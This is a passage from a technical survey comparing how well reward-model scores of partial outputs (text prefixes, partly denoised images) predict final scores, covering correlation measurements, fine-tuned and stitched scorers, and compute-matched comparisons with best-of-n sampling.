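This prompt is an easy case for early scoring because a reply's first sentence usually shows whether it will refuse or help, and the reward model scores refusals much higher. Candidates that differ only in how well they explain something would be harder to separate early. Also, a reply shorter than 256 tokens is already complete at the checkpoint, so its early and final scores are identical.

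Sun and colleagues extended the test from one prompt to 100 random prompts from AlpacaFarm, a collection of general instructions for testing language models. They used the same generator and reward model, and calculated Pearson's correlation and Kendall's τ separately for each prompt. They plotted the two distributions and concluded that partial and final rewards are positively correlated. Calculating the figures per prompt is the right choice because a program that drops candidates only compares replies to the same prompt.

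In *TreeBoN*, Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024) came to the opposite conclusion. They tracked a reward model's score sentence by sentence through replies that Llama3-8B wrote to AlpacaFarm prompts. In one reply, which explained how to estimate a variance, the score dropped by 6.13 at the sentence that announced a formula and ended in a colon, then rose by 4.12 two sentences later, when the reply began to explain the symbols. The running total of the changes, starting from zero, was 6.2 before the announcement, 0.1 after it and 10.2 at the end. A program that compared candidates at the colon could easily have dropped this reply.

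Large jumps in score can distort early rankings because candidates reach their formulas and colons at different points. At any fixed number of tokens, the reward model scores some candidates mid-sentence and others at the end of a sentence. If all the scores fell together, the candidates' order would not change.

Qiu and colleagues also tested the ranking itself, on replies of up to 192 tokens to one AlpacaFarm prompt. A reward model based on Llama-7B scored each reply at exactly a third of its length and again at the last natural break before that point. They used the entropy rule from CARDS to find the breaks. They report "barely any correlation" between the early scores and the score of the full reply. The correlation was slightly stronger at the natural breaks, but still very weak.

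The two findings are compatible, because they come from different reward models and the early score came after 256 tokens in one case and at most 64 in the other. A prefix can become much more informative between 64 and 256 tokens. The 192-token limit may also have weakened the correlation. Qiu and colleagues print two replies sentence by sentence, and both stop mid-sentence. If the limit also cut off replies in the correlation test, the reward model scored fragments both times, and the supposedly final scores were unstable too.

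### Scores within a reasoning step

The highest correlations for text come from process reward models. Cheshmi and colleagues scored steps of mathematical reasoning after a fixed number of tokens, which they varied from 8 to 512, and again when the step was complete. Pearson's correlation between the two scores exceeded 0.78 at 32 tokens. At 64 tokens, both Pearson's correlation and Kendall's τ exceeded 0.9, and they levelled off after that. In the text, Cheshmi and colleagues specify neither the generator nor the number of samples behind these figures.

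They also compared scores taken halfway through a step with scores at its end. A linear fit explained 63% of the variance in the end-of-step scores with the reward model Llemma-MetaMath-7B and 72% with MathShepherd-Mistral-7B. The corresponding Pearson correlations are 0.79 and 0.85, somewhat above the 0.71 that the √(τ/L) model gives for the halfway point.

"Final" here refers to the end of one reasoning step, not the end of the solution. A correct line of algebra can belong to an approach that doesn't solve the problem, and a later step can introduce a mistake. In the earlier example of ten steps that are each correct with probability 0.9, knowing that the first step is correct raises the chance of a fully correct solution only from 35% to 39%. An early score could therefore predict the step's final score almost perfectly and still be of little use for predicting whether the answer is correct.

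Short steps may also inflate the figures. In this method a step ends at a line break, and many lines of mathematics have fewer than 64 tokens. For these lines, the checkpoint score already covers the complete step, so it matches the final score.

Cheshmi and colleagues tested how early rejection affects final answers by running a search that dropped weak candidates after 32 tokens of each step. The smallest search with MathShepherd as the scorer kept four candidates. In that search, early rejection lowered Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on SAT-MATH, a set of school-level exam questions, from 37.1% to 30.8%, but raised Qwen2.5-3B's from 37.9% to 41.5%. If scores at the end of a step reliably predicted whether the final answer was correct, replacing them with less accurate early scores should have reduced accuracy for both models. The increase may be due to chance, or the scores of complete steps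 may also be poor predictors.

### Partly denoised images

Yu and colleagues provide the most detailed measurements for images. Their main generator was Flux.1-dev, a large flow model, which they ran for 35 steps with a deterministic sampler. They generated 20 images for each of 100 prompts. After 7, 14 and 21 steps, they decoded the one-step prediction of the clean image, scored it and compared the ranking with that of the finished images. They use ImageReward, HPSv2.1 and PickScore elsewhere in the paper, but do not specify which reward model they used for these measurements.

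| Denoising steps completed | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the right order | Recall of the best image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 of 35 (20%) | 0.258 | 63% | 0.712 |
| 14 of 35 (40%) | 0.521 | 76% | 0.863 |
| 21 of 35 (60%) | 0.693 | 85% | 0.944 |

After 20% of the steps, the early scores order 63% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. The signal is weak but real. For a single prompt with 20 images, Kendall's τ between unrelated scores would typically vary by about 0.16 around zero. Yu and colleagues' aim of keeping the best candidate suggests that they calculated τ for each prompt and averaged the results. If so, the average for unrelated scores over 100 prompts would vary by only about 0.016.

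If the scores are roughly normal, the three values of Kendall's τ correspond to Pearson correlations of about 0.39, 0.73 and 0.89. Keeping the single image with the best score after 7 steps would then give about 39% of the gain from choosing among finished images, and doing so after 14 steps would give about 73%. The Pearson correlation rises about twice as much between 20% and 40% of the steps as between 40% and 60%.

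The recall figures look better than they are because they average over cuts that keep anywhere from the top 10% to the top 90% of candidates. Random scores would give about 0.5. With 20 images, a recall of 0.712 after 7 steps means that the eventual winner ranks about seventh on average at that point. It ranks about fourth after 14 steps and second or third after 21. A program that keeps the ten highest-scoring images after 7 steps will probably still have the winner, but one that keeps only the top two could easily lose it.

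The pattern was similar for two other generators on the same prompts. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, Kendall's τ rose from 0.253 after 7 steps to 0.708 after 21. It rose more slowly for SDXL, an older diffusion model, from 0.274 to 0.591. Recall after 7 steps was 0.637 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and 0.679 for SDXL, both lower than for Flux.

The sampler used for Flux is deterministic, so each latent determines its final image. All the disagreement between early and final scores in the table therefore comes from the blurred prediction and how the reward model scores it. Fine-tuning the reward model on such predictions increases the agreement.

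### Why cartoonish pictures score too high

Some of the disagreement comes from the early bias towards cartoonish pictures. Yu and colleagues trace this bias to the reward models giving much higher scores to images with fine, sharp detail. An early prediction already shows the sharp outlines of a flat cartoon but not the textures of a detailed painting.

Suppose a cartoon will end with a score of 0.30 and a painting with 0.33. If missing detail lowers the cartoon's early score by 0.02 and the painting's by 0.08, the early scores are 0.28 and 0.25, and the program drops the better picture. This can happen because missing detail lowers the two scores by different amounts, even if the reward model doesn't favor cartoons among finished images.

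Generating more candidates does not average this error away as it might if the error were random. A larger pool is more likely to contain a few simple pictures that look finished early, which can displace the detailed ones. The bias should do the most harm when the prompt leaves the style open. If the prompt asks for a cartoon, all the candidates benefit from the bias to a similar extent.

Yu and colleagues illustrate the bias with predictions made 60% of the way through denoising, when overall agreement is already fairly high. High average agreement can therefore hide a consistent bias against one kind of image. Their figures do not show how much of the misranking comes from this bias and how much is random. Separating the two would require comparing early and final scores by style.

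### A sampler with fresh noise at every stage

*Know Your Step* (Yue, Ye et al., 2026) reports much higher correlations. Its method trains flow models to generate good images in very few steps. The sampler predicts the clean image in one step, mixes that prediction with fresh noise at a lower noise level, and predicts again. With four evenly spaced stages, it predicts at t = 1, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, and the fourth prediction is the output. Across 1,000 training prompts, the PickScore of the fourth prediction had a Pearson correlation of 0.68 with that of the second and 0.84 with that of the third. For the CLIP score, which measures how similar an image is to its prompt, the correlations were 0.72 and 0.88.

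Two features of this set-up could raise the correlations. The "final" image is a one-step prediction from a noisy latent, so it may share some of the blur of the earlier predictions. The training also rewards every prediction from the second onwards. If the generator had already been trained this way, which the paper does not specify, its early predictions would be better than an ordinary model's. The fresh noise lowers the correlations, because it lets the picture change between stages.

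### Why the figures cannot simply be lined up

| Source | Early score | "Final" score | Candidates compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | After 256 tokens | Complete reply | 1,000 replies to one prompt; 100 further prompts | Positive, shown in plots |
| Qiu and colleagues | After a third of the reply | Complete reply, up to 192 tokens | Replies to one prompt | Very weak |
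| Cheshmi and colleagues | After 32 or 64 tokens | End of one reasoning step | Not specified | Pearson above 0.78, then above 0.9 |
| Yu and colleagues | After 20%, 40% or 60% of the steps | Finished image | 20 images for each of 100 prompts | Kendall 0.26, 0.52 and 0.69 |
| Yue and colleagues | Second or third of four predictions | Fourth prediction | Images across 1,000 prompts | Pearson 0.68–0.72, then 0.84–0.88 |

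The table gives 0.9 for process reward models after 64 tokens and 0.26 for image reward models after a fifth of the denoising steps. These two measurements differ in almost every way, including the statistic, so the gap is not good evidence that process reward models are far better at predicting final scores early.

#### Pooling over prompts

Some prompts are easier than others and produce high scores at every stage. A correlation calculated across prompts counts this as successful prediction, although it does not help a program choose between candidates for one prompt. In a simple model where each prompt shifts its early and final scores by the same amount, and both have the same spread,

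pooled correlation = B + (1 − B) · correlation within a prompt,

where B is the share of the score variance that comes from differences between prompts.

Yue and colleagues report a figure of 0.68 pooled across prompts, while the Flux measurements imply 0.39 within a prompt after 20% of the steps. This gap could come largely from how the two studies group the images. If prompts accounted for half the variance in PickScore, the pooled 0.68 would correspond to only 0.36 within a prompt, close to the Flux figure. If they accounted for 30%, it would correspond to 0.54.

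Pooling may also affect the mathematics results. Hard problems probably lower both the partial and complete scores of their steps, and a solution that already contains an error may score badly at every later step.

#### How much the candidates differ

The same scorer can show a high correlation on varied candidates and a low one on similar candidates. If the early score equals the final score plus a random error, the correlation is

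σ/√(σ² + e²),

where σ is the standard deviation of the final scores and e is that of the error. With an error of 1, the correlation is 0.71 when σ is 1 but only 0.45 when σ is 0.5. The bank-account prompt has a large σ, because it produces both refusals and dangerous advice. Flux tends to produce similar images for one prompt, which makes σ small. Some of the apparent weakness of early image scores may reflect this lack of variety.

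Process reward scores usually lie between 0 and 1, and may form one cluster of good steps and another of bad ones. An early score that separates the clusters gets a high Pearson correlation with the final score even if it cannot rank the good steps among themselves. A search needs that ranking to choose the best of several good steps.

#### What counts as 20%

After roughly a fifth of the generator's computation, a text model has produced a finished opening, while a diffusion model has produced a rough version of the whole image. Some denoising steps also make more progress than others. *Learning to Credit the Right Steps* (Li, Hao and colleagues, 2026) measures progress by the cosine similarity between the current latent and the final one, and gives more credit to steps that raise it more. This measure is useful for analysing finished runs, but it is unavailable during generation because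 it requires the final latent.

Text replies vary in length, so a checkpoint at a fixed number of tokens falls at different fractions of different replies. After 256 tokens, one reply may be complete and another barely started. The fraction is unknown until the reply ends, unless the program forces every reply to the same length.

#### The sampler sets the limit

A correlation of 0.5 can be close to the best possible value in one case and far below it in another. Let c be the highest correlation that any scorer could reach, which is the square root of the share of the reward's variance that the unfinished output determines. Random choices made after the checkpoint are unrelated to the early score, so

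correlation with the final reward = c · correlation with the value.

In the √(τ/L) model, c is 0.71 halfway through a text, so a measured correlation of 0.5 means that the scorer's correlation with the true value is also 0.71. With a deterministic image sampler, c is 1, so the same measured correlation means that the scorer's correlation with the true value is 0.5.

#### Shared faults

Each of these measurements uses the same reward model for the early and final scores, so a fault that affects both raises the correlation. Yu and colleagues show cases where their search favoured complex backgrounds and figures with oversized heads. Both features are large enough to appear early, so a reward model that gives them high scores would seem to predict the final score well without identifying better pictures.

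### What a fair comparison would require

A fair test would use the same procedure for text and image generators. For each of a few hundred prompts, it would generate about 20 texts and 20 images, score them after the same shares of the total computation, and calculate for each prompt separately how well the early and final scores agree. The total should include the computation used for scoring and decoding. The texts should be finished before the final scoring and similar in length, so that a 20% checkpoint means the same for each one.

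The two rewards can't be identical, since one judges text and the other images, but they could measure the same kind of thing, such as the share of the prompt's requirements that the output meets. The experimenters would also need prompts on which the finished candidates differ to a similar degree for both generators. Otherwise, early scores would seem to predict final scores better for the generator with more varied outputs.

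An early score may correlate weakly with the final reward because the scorer is poor or because the unfinished output could still turn out in different ways. Completing each unfinished output at least twice with fresh randomness helps separate these causes. Across the candidates for one prompt, the correlation between the final rewards of paired completions estimates c², where c is the highest correlation any early score can have with the final reward. If the paired rewards correlate at 0.5, c is about 0.71. With a deterministic sampler, the paired completions are identical and c is 1, so those results should be reported separately.

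Sampling more completions per state would also show which statistic of the final reward the early score should predict. Singhal and colleagues suggest the expected reward when the possible rewards from a state vary little, or the 10th percentile when the aim is to avoid poor results. Two scorers could correlate equally well with the average reward but differ in how well they identify risky candidates.

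The most useful result to report would be how often the best candidate survives a stated cut, such as dropping half the candidates after 20% of the computation. Kendall's τ could be reported as well, to measure agreement across the whole ranking. A second reward model or human judges should grade the finished outputs, so that faults of the first reward model do not count as successful prediction. A sample of 100 prompts with 20 candidates each would be large enough to distinguish an average τ of 0.26 from one of 0.52, because the statistical error would be around 0.02.

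None of the measurements above meets all these conditions. Even a study that did would be comparing text prefixes with noisy latents, which differ both in medium and in how the generator builds them. Separating the effects of these two differences requires an image generator that works token by token or a diffusion model that writes text.

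## Experiments that change the scorer and keep the sampler

Early scores may rank unfinished images poorly because the images do not yet determine the final reward, or because the reward models fail to use information in them. Researchers can test for the second cause by replacing the scorer while leaving the generator and sampler alone. The unfinished output still sets the limit c, the highest correlation that any early score can have with the final reward. If a new scorer ranks the same latents better, the old scorer failed to use information in them. If it does no better, c may be low or the new scorer may also be poor, so the swap can't show that information was missing.

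Swapping the scorer is a clean comparison only if nothing else changes. Some methods use the scorer both to rank candidates and to supply gradients that push the latents towards a higher reward. In these methods, changing the scorer changes the images as well as their ranking.

### A classifier trained on noisy images

Singhal and colleagues compared two scorers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their generator did not take a class label as input, so the steering had to produce the requested class. The reward was the logarithm of the probability that a classifier gave to that class. With four particles and the difference potential, the average probability in the finished images was 0.59 when the classifier scored the one-step clean prediction, and 0.88 with a classifier trained on noisy images. Switching to the max potential had less effect, raising the first figure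 to 0.65 and leaving the second at 0.88.

This swap changed more than the scorer, because the learned classifier also supplied the gradients. The gradients probably contributed more than resampling did. If the classes are about equally common, an unguided generator produces the requested one about once in 1,000 images, so four particles would rarely include an image that resampling could favour.

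In another of the paper's experiments, which used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with four particles, adding gradients raised the average ImageReward score from 0.898 to 1.290. The ImageNet result is therefore good evidence that training on noisy images improves guidance, but weak evidence that it improves ranking. Text diffusion models were the only ones in which Singhal and colleagues swapped scorers without using gradients.

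### Fine-tuning a reward model on early predictions

Yu and colleagues ran a cleaner test with their noise-aware reward fine-tuning, or NARF. It uses no gradients during generation, and its deterministic sampler stays the same. The training works as follows:

1. Run Flux.1-dev on 5,000 prompts, with four starting noise arrays for each.
2. Decode the one-step clean prediction at several steps of each run.
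3. Label each prediction with the score that the original reward model gives to the finished image from the same run.
4. Fine-tune a copy of the reward model to predict this label from the early picture, using a squared-error loss.

No one has to label images by hand. In the earlier example of the cartoon and the painting, NARF uses the finished painting's score as the target for the blurred version, so the reward model can learn to stop penalising missing texture that will appear later.

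Yu and colleagues add two refinements, a curriculum and a mechanism called Repel. The curriculum starts with late, nearly clean predictions and moves back towards noisier ones, saving a separate version of the reward model for each checkpoint. Repel pushes apart the internal features of images generated together for one prompt. This makes the images differ more, so the reward model has clearer contrasts to learn from.

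They tested the result on 100 new prompts with 20 images each. The table gives Kendall's τ between early and final scores.

| Reward model | After 20% of the steps | After 40% | After 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.258 | 0.521 | 0.693 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.396 | 0.636 | 0.699 |
| Fine-tuned with curriculum | 0.368 | 0.638 | 0.699 |
| Fine-tuned with Repel | 0.417 | 0.642 | 0.736 |
| Fine-tuned with both | 0.410 | 0.645 | 0.736 |

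After 20% of the steps, the full method puts about 70% of pairs in the right order, up from 63%. The eventual winner ranks about fifth of 20 on average instead of seventh. If the scores are roughly normal, the Pearson correlation rises from 0.39 to 0.60. Both reward models scored the same kind of blurred picture, so the original model's additional errors came from how it scored the picture.

Plain fine-tuning accounts for most of the early gain. The curriculum slightly lowers Kendall's τ at 20%, with or without Repel, but slightly raises the chance of keeping the best image. Without Repel, fine-tuning adds almost nothing at 60%, where the predictions already look much more like finished images.

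The reward model also improved early rankings for generators it had not trained on. At 20% of the steps, Kendall's τ rose from 0.253 to 0.351 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium and from 0.274 to 0.361 for SDXL. These gains are about 60% as large as the gain on Flux. Much of what the reward model learned must therefore concern blurred predictions in general rather than how Flux completes them.

Yu and colleagues then used the scores to drop the weaker half of the candidates after every seven of 35 steps. They used the fine-tuned versions at the first three checkpoints and the original reward model after that, so only the early scores changed. Without Repel, fine-tuning had these effects on the final rewards:

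| Reward | No selection | Original early scores | Fine-tuned early scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 1.163 | 1.582 | 1.820 |
| HPSv2.1 | 0.3114 | 0.3338 | 0.3349 |
| PickScore | 22.89 | 23.63 | 23.72 |

Measured from the rewards without selection, fine-tuning increased the gain by 57% for ImageReward, 12% for PickScore and only 5% for HPSv2.1.

The ImageReward result looks too large to come from better selection alone. The methods in the paper's main comparison have a budget of about six complete runs, which allows at most 15 starting images under this schedule. If rewards are roughly normally distributed, the best of 15 is on average 1.74 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of six is 1.27 above. Even perfect early scores would then gain only 37% more than best-of-six. The strongest competing method in this test reached 1.534, a gain of 0.371 over no selection, while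 pruning with the fine-tuned scores gained 0.657, or 77% more. Unless the budgets differed or the rewards were far from normal, something besides the ranking must have contributed, so the agreement figures are better evidence of what fine-tuning did.

### Joining a generator to a reward model

NARF still scores a decoded picture. *Stitched Value Model for Diffusion Alignment* instead scores the noisy latent directly, with a network called StitchVM. The early layers of a diffusion model process the latent, a small connecting layer translates the result, and the later layers of an image reward model turn it into a score:

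V(z_t) = r_late(S(u_early(z_t))).

Here u_early is the diffusion part, S is the connecting layer and r_late is the rest of the reward model. The diffusion part has already learned to handle noise, and the reward model has learned to score images.

The two parts fit together only if the connecting layer can translate the features of one into those of the other. To find a suitable join, the method takes 200 clean images and adds noise to their latents. For every candidate pair of layers, it finds the matrix W that minimises

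E‖W · u_early(z_t) − r_early(z_0)‖²,

where r_early(z_0) stands for the features that the reward model's own early layers compute from the clean image. This is an ordinary least-squares problem with an exact formula for its solution, so the program can test many joins without training a network for each. It chooses the pair with the smallest error among the first four blocks of the reward model.

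The paper checked this shortcut by training a stitched network for every possible join between Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and CLIP, a network that matches images with text. The score was the share of images and captions for which the network ranked the correct match first. Joins in CLIP's later blocks had about ten times the matching error of the early joins and scored below 5% even after fine-tuning, compared with around 49% for the early joins. Among the early joins, the matching error hardly predicted the score, so the formula is good at ruling out bad joins but not at finding the best one. The selected join scored 48.3%, while the best scored 49.7%.

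The method then briefly fine-tunes the connecting layer and the later reward layers, while the diffusion layers stay fixed. It adds noise to unlabelled images and trains the layers to reproduce what the original reward model computes from the clean versions. At a resolution of 512 × 512 pixels, finding the join and training the network takes about ten hours on one GH200 graphics processor for CLIP or HPSv2.

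#### What the network learns to predict

In theory, a squared-error loss on the scores leads to the average reward, but the experiments use a different loss. For CLIP and HPSv2, the score is the inner product of an image vector and a text vector, both of length 1. StitchVM trains mainly to match the image vector. If a latent could become several images, the best match of length 1 is the average of their vectors divided by that average's length. The score is then

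average score of the possible images / length of their average vector.

The less the possible images resemble each other, the shorter their average vector and the higher the resulting score. If two equally likely images have vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.8, the average vector has a length of 0.95, and an average score of 0.300 becomes 0.316. This error would not change the ranking if it were the same for every candidate, but uncertainty varies between latents, so more uncertain latents may rank too high.

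#### Accuracy at different noise levels

The table gives the share of human preferences that each scorer matched on noisy latents, with HPSv2 instead of HPSv3 as the reward model. DiNa-LRM is a reward model trained on diffusion features with human preference labels. The autoencoder baseline again has no diffusion layers. Random guessing would give 50%.

| Scorer | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.5 | Noise 0.75 | Noise 0.9 |
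|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder baseline with HPSv2 | 79.7% | 76.4% | 71.5% | 62.8% |
| DiNa-LRM | 81.4% | 80.7% | 78.2% | 65.2% |
| StitchVM with HPSv2 | 81.8% | 80.9% | 78.9% | 74.7% |

The original HPSv2 reaches 83.3% on clean images. At a noise level of 0.9, StitchVM beats the autoencoder baseline by 12 points. It still falls short of HPSv2's clean-image score, and either the noise or the scorer could be the cause. StitchVM was also trained mostly on noise levels from the middle of the range, which may make it less accurate at the noisy end.

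How much accuracy the scorer keeps on noisy images depends on the task. With CLIP as the reward model, StitchVM ranked the correct caption for a photograph first in 52.5% of cases at a noise level of 0.5, 32.5% at 0.75 and 3.7% at 0.9, compared with 57.9% for the original CLIP on clean photographs. So at 0.9, the scorer can still make broad judgements of quality but can hardly match captions to photographs.

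Stitched versions of UnifiedReward, a reward model built on a language model, seem much more robust. The nine-billion-parameter version fell only from 84.4% on clean images to 79.3% at a noise level of 0.9. However, its benchmark tests whether the model can pick the better of two written answers about an image, so the language model may be able to reject many of the bad answers with little information from the image.

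These tests compare StitchVM only with other ways of scoring latents directly, not with the usual approach of applying the original reward model to the one-step clean prediction.

#### Guidance and particle steering

The guidance experiment replaces the one-step score. It uses diffusion posterior sampling (DPS), which adds the gradient of an estimated value to each sampling step. The standard version computes that gradient by backpropagating through the reward model, the decoder and the generator. The StitchVM version skips the decoder and most of the generator. The guidance strength was tuned separately for each version.

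On Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the stitched gradient did better on all three target rewards:

| Target reward | No guidance | One-step gradient | StitchVM gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 0.283 | 0.335 | 0.348 |
| Aesthetic score | 5.31 | 5.73 | 5.87 |
| CLIP | 28.86 | 33.01 | 33.12 |

The improvement is clear for the first two rewards but tiny for CLIP. With HPSv2, the time per image fell from 52.8 to 16.5 seconds, and peak memory fell by more than half. Like the ImageNet test, this experiment measures the quality of gradients, not the quality of rankings.

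The Feynman-Kac steering experiment uses StitchVM to rank candidates in an added selection step, while the standard one-step score still weights the particles. During roughly the first 40% of the steps, each of four particles draws two possible next latents, and StitchVM chooses between them. With HPSv2 as the target, this raised the HPSv2 score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.283 to 0.303 and its GenEval score from 0.62 to 0.69. The HPSv2 score rose much less on the larger Stable Diffusion 3.5 (0.308 to 0.310) and on Flux (0.314 to 0.318).

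If StitchVM's scores were random, using them to choose between the two latents would be the same as drawing one. The gains suggest that the early scores contain useful information. They do not show that StitchVM ranks latents better than the one-step score, because the paper did not use the one-step score to make the same choice. Doing so would take more computation, since each extra latent would need another run of the generator's network and the decoder. StitchVM's lower computation is an advantage in itself. On Flux, eight particles, each with six possible next latents, matched 14 ordinary particles with a third less computation.

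The large gain on the medium-sized model may have another cause. Best-of-four scored 0.284 there, barely above the 0.282 of a single image from the default sampler. If best-of-four used the random sampler that particle steering needs, that sampler may have lowered the quality of the candidates, and StitchVM may have partly made up for the loss.

### Trained and untrained scorers in text

Among the text experiments, Rashid and colleagues come closest to changing only the scorer. They keep the ARGS rule but replace its reward model with the one they trained on pairs of prefixes. In tests with two language models on three datasets, their method did better than ARGS and Controlled Decoding, and about as well as PPO and DPO, which retrain the language model.

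Besides changing the type of input, the swap gives the reward model many more training examples from the same human choices, because each pair of replies now supplies a comparison at every prefix length. Some of the improvement could come from the extra examples alone.

Better prefix scores also do not make the rule exact. Rashid and colleagues prove that the probability of the next token is proportional to

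π_i(first i tokens) / π_{i−1}(first i − 1 tokens),

where π_i is the language model's distribution over prefixes of length i, tilted by the reward model's scores for those prefixes. In exact steering, both distributions would come from the same tilted distribution over complete replies. Here every length has its own target, and these targets need not agree.

In the comparison by Xu and colleagues, GenARM's replies also clearly beat those of ARGS, with GPT-4 as the judge. GenARM differs from ARGS in the form of its reward model as well as in how it treats prefixes, so better prefix scores probably don't explain all of its advantage.

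The evidence from Controlled Decoding is less direct, because Mudgal and colleagues compared their trained scorers with best-of-n and with methods that retrain the language model, but not with a reward model applied to prefixes without further training. The saving of up to ten times over best-of-n shows that trained prefix scores are useful, but not how much the training contributed.

Part of the saving comes from choosing repeatedly. Mudgal and colleagues bound how far each choice among K candidates can move the output from the language model's own distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

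log K − (K − 1)/K.

Best-of-50 chooses once, so its bound is 2.9. Blockwise decoding with six candidates has a bound of 0.96 per block, or 3.8 over four blocks. It can therefore apply more selection in total with fewer candidates, even if its scores are less accurate than those of finished replies.

Mudgal and colleagues swapped one trained scorer for another. CD-Q clearly outperformed CD-FUDGE on the task that rewarded long replies, which suggests that a scorer trained on prefixes can still be inaccurate if its training target is noisy.

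### What training adds in each medium

Training on unfinished samples corrects a different fault in each medium. Without it, an image reward model scores blurred images inaccurately. NARF fixes this by training the model on blurred images paired with their final scores. A text prefix is legible, but a reward model without this training may score it as a complete reply. With training, the model learns which beginnings tend to lead to good replies.

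The sizes of the gains in the image and text experiments can't be compared directly, because the image experiments measured how well early scores agree with final ones, while the text experiments mostly evaluated the finished replies. A fair comparison would need Kendall's τ for trained and untrained prefix scorers on the same unsteered texts.

The image scorers also seem to lose less accuracy on finished outputs during training than the text scorers do. On images with almost no noise, StitchVM was 1.5 points less accurate than the original HPSv2. On complete replies, the prefix scorers of Mudgal and colleagues were eight points less accurate than their reward model. One likely reason is that StitchVM retains most of a trained reward model, while the prefix scorers began as a general language model and had to learn what makes a good reply.

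Scorers for both text and images can work with generators they were not trained on. Mudgal and colleagues report that their prefix scorer improved a language model new to it without further training. A StitchVM scorer built from the medium Stable Diffusion 3.5 model steered the large model almost as well as a scorer built from the large model, with scores of 0.309 and 0.310 when HPSv2 was the target.

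### Why an early gap remains

In Yu and colleagues' experiment, Kendall's τ between scores after 20% of the steps and final scores is only 0.41, even after fine-tuning. The corresponding Pearson correlation is 0.60, so the early scores explain about 36% of the variance in final scores. In text, later random choices could account for much of the other 64%.

That explanation does not work for Flux, because its deterministic sampler makes c equal to 1. The loss must therefore occur between the latent and the score.

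A scorer that takes the decoded picture as input may not be able to distinguish two latents that lead to different textures, because textures are so faint in an early prediction. The best it can do then is give both latents the average of their final rewards.

StitchVM scores the latent directly, so it doesn't need a decoded picture. But it trains on finished images with random noise added, which suits a stochastic sampler better than a deterministic one. In the Gaussian example whose reward depends equally on layout and texture, even if a scorer of this kind were perfectly trained, its scores at t = 0.8 would have a correlation of only 0.75 with the final rewards of deterministic runs. A latent scorer trained on the outcomes of deterministic runs, as NARF is, would not have this limit.

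After seven steps, however, the network would still have to predict in one pass what the generator does in the remaining 28. It may do this well for features that are already nearly settled, such as the layout, but not for details that depend on many later steps. A larger scorer might narrow the gap, and so might more training data, since Yu and colleagues used only about 20,000 runs.

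## Experiments at equal compute: early scoring against best-of-n

Early scores may not be worth computing even when they agree fairly well with final ones. Each score takes time, and dropping a candidate wastes the compute already used on it. Best-of-n would use that compute to generate more finished outputs, which reward models judge more reliably. If a method gets a higher reward than best-of-n with the same total compute, generator and sampler, its early scores must have helped.

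### What an early score has to achieve

If final rewards are normally distributed, the best of n candidates lies on average e(n) standard deviations above the mean, with e(4) = 1.03, e(8) = 1.42 and e(13) = 1.67. Suppose a program can afford n complete runs. It starts m candidates, scores them after a fraction f of the run and finishes only the best one. The costs match when

f · m + (1 − f) = n.

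The expected gain is ρ · e(m), where ρ is the correlation between early and final scores, so the program beats best-of-n only if ρ > e(n)/e(m). With a budget of four runs and a score at the quarter mark, m is 13 and ρ must exceed 0.62. Scoring at the halfway mark instead lowers m to 7, and ρ must exceed 0.76. Both toy models from the theory above have a correlation of 0.71 at the halfway mark, so this program would lose to best-of-4 in both. Dropping candidates in several rounds is safer, because it chooses among the last few using later, more reliable scores.

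*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) notes that each additional generation adds less reward. Increasing n from 120 to 3,840 adds about one standard deviation of reward, no more than increasing it from one to four. When n is large, a modest gain in reward can therefore correspond to a very large saving in compute. Papers on text often report the saving, while papers on images often report the gain, which makes the text results look more dramatic than they are.

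### Counting the cost

The simplest measure of compute for text is the number of generated tokens, but it leaves out the compute used by the scorer. *Off-the-Shelf LLMs as Process Scorers* (2026) compares methods at matched budgets. In one of them, a small language model writes the solutions and a process reward model with 72 billion parameters scores every step, so counting only generated tokens would leave out most of the computation.

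The number of candidates can also be a misleading measure of compute. *GPRM* (2026) tests a process reward model with best-of-8 and with a guided search that also uses eight candidates. The reward model requires a continuation of the solution to score a step, so the search completes all eight candidates at every step. For a solution with ten equal steps, the search generates up to 44 complete solutions' worth of text, compared with eight for best-of-8.

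For images, Guimarães and Perona count denoising steps. If k_t candidates are active at step t of T, the cost in complete runs is

(k_1 + k_2 + … + k_T)/T.

This measure leaves out the decoder and the reward model, which add relatively little compute when the generator is large. Yu and colleagues report that a 512 × 512 image from Flux takes about 9.9 trillion operations to denoise and 1.2 trillion to decode. They also call the decoding overhead negligible at around 30 steps, so the denoising figure is presumably for a single step.

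### Dropping partial replies

The largest reported saving in text comes from Speculative Rejection, which Sun and colleagues based on their finding that partial and final rewards are correlated. It starts with far more replies than would fit in the graphics processor's (GPU's) memory at full length. Whenever memory is nearly full, the reward model scores the partial replies, and the program drops the lowest-scoring fixed share and continues generating the rest.

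The baseline was best-of-120, which just fits on one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. Sun and colleagues then doubled n repeatedly, up to 3,840, which takes 32 GPUs to run in the same time. With Llama-3-8B as the generator and RM-Mistral-7B as the reward model, Speculative Rejection on one GPU reached a reward that best-of-n needed between 16 and 32 GPUs to match.

Early scoring accounts for only part of this saving. Suppose the program starts with 3,840 replies and drops half of them each time memory fills, and that the prompt takes up no memory. The first cut comes at 1/32 of the full length, the second at 1/16, and so on until the last cut, at half the full length, leaves 120 replies. The program then generates about as many tokens as 420 complete replies, a ninth of what best-of-3,840 needs. The rest comes from the hardware. Generating one more token for each reply in a small batch leaves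 much of the processor idle, so a larger early batch adds little running time.

The software may also have contributed, because Speculative Rejection ran on its own optimised code while best-of-n used a public library's standard generation function. Sun and colleagues attribute part of an unexpectedly large speed-up with the generator Mistral-7B to an inefficiency in that library.

They also checked whether the replies were better by asking GPT-4-Turbo to compare them with those from best-of-120. They used another reward model, ArmoRM-Llama-3-8B, for the scoring.

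| Generator | Best-of-3,840 | Speculative Rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 76.1% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | 59.2% | 73.6% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 53.4% | 55.5% |

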